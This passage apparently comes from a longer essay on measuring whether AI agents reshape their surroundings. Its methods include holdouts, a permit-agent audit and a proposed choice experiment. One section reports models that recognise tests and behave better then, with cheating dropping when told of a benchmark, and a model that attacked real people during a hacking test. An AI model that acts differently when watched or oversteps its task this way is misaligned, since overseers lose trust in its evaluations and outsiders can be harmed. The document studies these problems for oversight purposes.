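People may object to leaving anyone out of a system that works. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) addresses this objection for risk scores, such as those doctors use to decide which patients need attention. If doctors act on a score and prevent an illness, later data no longer show how likely the illness was without their help. An updated score trained on those data may then be wrong for everyone. The paper proposes training the update on a holdout, a group of people who got no score. The group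 must be large enough to make the new score accurate, but small enough to limit how many people go without the benefit. The paper argues that holdouts are often the more ethical choice, since they confine the harm from inaccurate predictions to one group, while the alternatives spread it across the whole population.

That argument is strongest when the score needs regular updating and the harm to the holdout is small. It would be harder to accept if the holdout were denied a treatment that saves lives. In the permit agent's case, people in the holdout would get the service they had before.

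Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for cases where the operator can set the model's decisions but has no control group. Their method, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's decisions with a fixed pattern and then reverses the pattern. For example, a video platform could promote short videos and not long ones for a month, then swap them. If the share of short videos repeatedly grows in the months when the platform promotes them, promotion is probably the cause, because an existing trend would not keep reversing with the pattern.

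In simulations, CheckerBoard detected strong effects reliably but needed longer periods to detect weak ones. It also performed worse when the real model made more of the decisions. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, and 20% is high for a test set to raise an alarm only when chance was an unlikely explanation. The researchers tested it on artificial data and on three real datasets to which they had added the effect, so it has not yet been shown to work on a live service. It would be impractical for a bank, which would have to approve and refuse loans in a pattern that ignored whether applicants could repay.

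### How far a search engine can move people

Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment without the company's help. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's shopping service in search results. The dispute was partly about how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera* with Powermeter, an extension that people installed in their own browsers.

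Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone or change it. It might swap the first and second results, swap the first and third, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement, so they didn't see the results move. The researchers also discarded each person's first four days of clicks, in case people behaved differently while they were still thinking about the study.

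Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The top result normally got 43% of clicks, but it got 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches that bring up shopping boxes, its clicks fell by 66% when it was moved down one place and advertisements and boxes appeared above the results.

Performative power is the largest average change a firm could cause, so any change measured in an experiment is a lower limit on it. The two-place move lowered the top result's share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over those clicks is at least 0.27.

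Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimate what this could mean for a business. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors click when the site is among the top two results, so these clicks bring in 56% of its traffic. If a new arrangement of the results cuts such clicks by about 53% on average, Google can redirect roughly 30% of the site's visitors.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks, even when the extension had put it there. Judging a search engine's ranking only by clicks would therefore tend to make the ranking look right. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than results the extension had moved there, so people were also responding to how useful the results were.

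If people in the study had clicked on what they wanted regardless of its position, swapping results would have made no difference. The exact figures are less certain for the wider public because the researchers recruited participants through personal contact or email. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, where the effect of position seemed even larger.

For the question of reshaping people, the study's main limit is its assumption that people's behavior in each search is unaffected by how earlier results were arranged. The researchers needed this assumption to test several arrangements on the same person, and they kept the changes small to make it plausible. The study therefore measured immediate effects on clicks and could not detect lasting changes in anyone's tastes or habits. It shows that Google can substantially change what people click, but not that Google uses this power to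 make them more predictable.

When nobody can run an experiment, existing data may be enough. Hardt and colleagues used figures from an earlier study of search advertising, which found that an advertisement in the top slot got 21% more clicks than one in the second slot. That study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, which should otherwise be similar. The absolute difference was small. The second slot got roughly 23 clicks for every 1,000 times an advertisement appeared, and the top slot got about 5 more.

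### What happened to the misfits

If the number of unusual applications falls, investigators can learn what happened to the people who would have made them by tracing each case on a list of earlier misfits. A misfit is *understood* if the agent or a clerk dealt correctly with the case as it was, *converted* if the case changed to fit an existing category, *excluded* if the system refused it, and *driven away* if the person gave up or went elsewhere.

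Suppose that in each group of districts, the city lists 200 people who were planning unusual buildings before the agent arrived, then interviews them a year later.

| | Districts with the agent | Holdout districts |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | 60 | 110 |
| Converted | 70 | 40 |
| Excluded | 30 | 20 |
| Driven away | 40 | 30 |

The agent's records might show 130 approved applications in its districts, all handled without help. The interviews show that fewer than half of those applicants got permission for what they had wanted to build. In the holdout, 30 people gave up while dealing with clerks, so it would be unfair to blame the agent for all 40 who gave up in its districts.

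The survey in Jharkhand that found real households behind most of the cancelled ration cards was an audit of this kind.

An audit has to examine the cases themselves as well as the agent's logs, because an agent can put a case that doesn't fit into the wrong category and log it as understood. The audit also needs a list of cases that starts before the agent had any influence. If an agent reviews building applications for a city, for example, a list of applications will leave out an architect who never drew a houseboat because she heard the agent was difficult. The city could find some of these people by interviewing architects and builders, but it will miss others.

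A list of people who don't fit a city's categories could be dangerous, as Amsterdam's map of its Jewish residents was under the German occupation. A city that keeps such a list should limit who can see it and delete it after the audit.

### Variety over time

Tracing people is expensive, so few institutions will do it every month. They can more easily track how varied their cases are. One measure is the chance that two cases picked at random are of the same type. If a city's applications are 40% houses, 30% extensions, 20% shops and 10% everything else, that chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. If houses later make up 85% of applications and the other three types 5% each, the chance rises to 73%.

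The city needs several years of records from before the agent arrived, because variety may already have been falling. It also has to record the number of cases of each kind, not just their shares. If a new suburb doubles the number of ordinary houses while the number of houseboats stays at 50 a year, the share of houseboats falls even though people are building as many as before.

Choosing the types is harder. If the city uses the agent's own categories, it will miss any loss of variety within them. Counts by grade, for example, would not have shown how uniform Chicago's mixed wheat had become. And if the agent adds new categories, variety will appear to grow even when nothing in the city has changed. A fixed list that somebody else drew up would be better, as would plain measurements such as floor area and building materials.

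A fall in variety is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause or of whether anyone minds. The main advantage of measuring variety is that it takes few enough resources to continue for decades. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### A choice between learning and steering

These methods all measure what happens around an agent, but they can't show whether it would improve its model or change the world to fit that model if it could do either. Researchers could test this in a simulated workplace where the agent can spend points on getting a better model or on removing the cases that don't fit its current one.

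Suppose a better model and a simpler world would each raise the agent's score by 10 points, but choosing the better model always deducts 4 points. The researchers vary the deduction for choosing the simpler world and see when the agent switches. The table shows three possible agents. One follows only its score, one acts as if tidy surroundings earned an extra 1.5 points, and one acts as if changing its surroundings deducted an extra 1.5.

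| Price of the simpler world | Follows its score | Favours tidy surroundings | Avoids changing its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simpler world | Simpler world | Simpler world |
| 3 | Simpler world | Simpler world | Better model |
| 5 | Better model | Simpler world | Better model |
| 6 | Better model | Better model | Better model |

The penalty for steering at which an agent switches to learning therefore measures how strongly it leans towards one or the other, separately from its interest in the score. A single choice would reveal much less, since all three agents steer when the penalty is 2 and learn when it is 6.

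The researchers could then tell the agent that the awkward cases are people who will lose a service, without deducting points for this. They could also let it ask a person what to do. They should run another version in which the agent has to discover both options itself, because an agent that chooses well from a menu might still never think of learning when it is busy. But if one option is much easier to discover than the other, the test will measure that difference instead.

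It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment in full. Berseth, Rhinehart, Krueger and their colleagues ran parts of it by giving learners a way to change their surroundings, but none of them varied how hard it was to improve the learner's model relative to how hard it was to simplify the world. The experiment looks fairly cheap to run with today's language models, which can work in a simulated office from written instructions.

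### Models that suspect a test

A choice in a simulated office is informative only if the agent would make the same choice in a real one. A model may choose differently if it has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found signs that this is becoming a serious problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (also reported in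 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

There is some evidence that the newest models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the tester added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

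*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during an audit and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Researchers could measure this in the choice experiment by running it with and without clues that it is a test.

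Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking abilities, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. By the same reasoning, if an agent removes all the houseboats from a simulated city, that is important evidence that it might do the same in a real one.

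Holdouts and audits suffer less from this problem because they measure what happened to real applications. If an agent handled every application properly because it might be a test, the architects would still get their permits. These methods can still fail if the agent can tell which districts the auditors are watching.

### Changes that are easy to misread

Sometimes no unaffected group is left for comparison. If every city adopts the same permit agent in the same year, none can serve as a holdout. Even Powermeter's baseline, Google's normal page, was affected, because people had already spent years learning to trust the top result. Institutions can partly avoid this problem if they plan early enough to collect data before introducing an agent and to introduce it in stages.

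Slow effects are also difficult to detect with holdouts. After one year, a holdout would have made spruce look like an excellent choice to German foresters. Keeping part of a city or forest separate for 80 years would be expensive, and political pressure to end the experiment would grow with each year of good results. A few small long-term holdouts are probably more realistic than many large ones.

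Harmless standardisation can look exactly like the harmful kind. When Baltimore's neighbours switched to a standard hydrant coupling, a measure of variety would have fallen even though every fire crew's equipment would have fitted better. An audit of misfits can help distinguish the two if interviewers ask people who changed to fit the categories whether they mind. Someone who gave up an odd staircase to save £2,000 may be delighted, but someone who gave up a houseboat may have lost their home. However, people can adapt to a loss until they no longer report it, and interviewers can't ask future residents who might have liked a houseboat.

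An agent's operators may also do the reshaping for it. City staff who are tired of complaints might ban unusual designs because the agent handles them badly, much as the engineers at OpenAI rearranged their code for Codex. A holdout would correctly count the ban as an effect of introducing the agent, since it wouldn't have happened otherwise, but that wouldn't mean the agent had steered anyone. To distinguish the operators' reshaping from the agent's, the city could record who proposed each change, or run a third group of districts in which the agent works under rules that staff can't alter. The remedies also differ, because retraining the agent won't stop its operators from banning houseboats.

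### What would count against the pressure

The claim that agents tend to reshape the world should be falsifiable. The strongest evidence against it would be an agent that had not reshaped its surroundings after years of use, even though it was rewarded for better fit, could influence the cases it received, and found steering them easier than learning. If an agent has no power over its surroundings, their staying the same is not evidence of what it would do if it had some.

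Suppose the permit agent meets those conditions and its error falls from 25% to 12%. The evidence would count against the pressure if the new model also got about 12% of the old applications wrong, while the old model still got about 25% of the new ones wrong. Unusual buildings would also need to be as common in the agent's districts as in the holdout, with enough applications to rule out a meaningful decline, and most of the 200 misfits would need to have permission for the buildings they had originally planned. If several agents in different kinds of work showed this pattern, the worry would look much weaker.

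An agent in the choice experiment that always picks whichever option earns more reward, improving its model or steering the world to fit it, has no special preference for a tidy world. That result counts against one explanation of the pressure, but the agent still steers whenever steering earns more, and its designers may not control when that happens. Evidence against the pressure itself would be an agent that chooses the better model, or asks a person, even when removing the awkward cases would earn it more.
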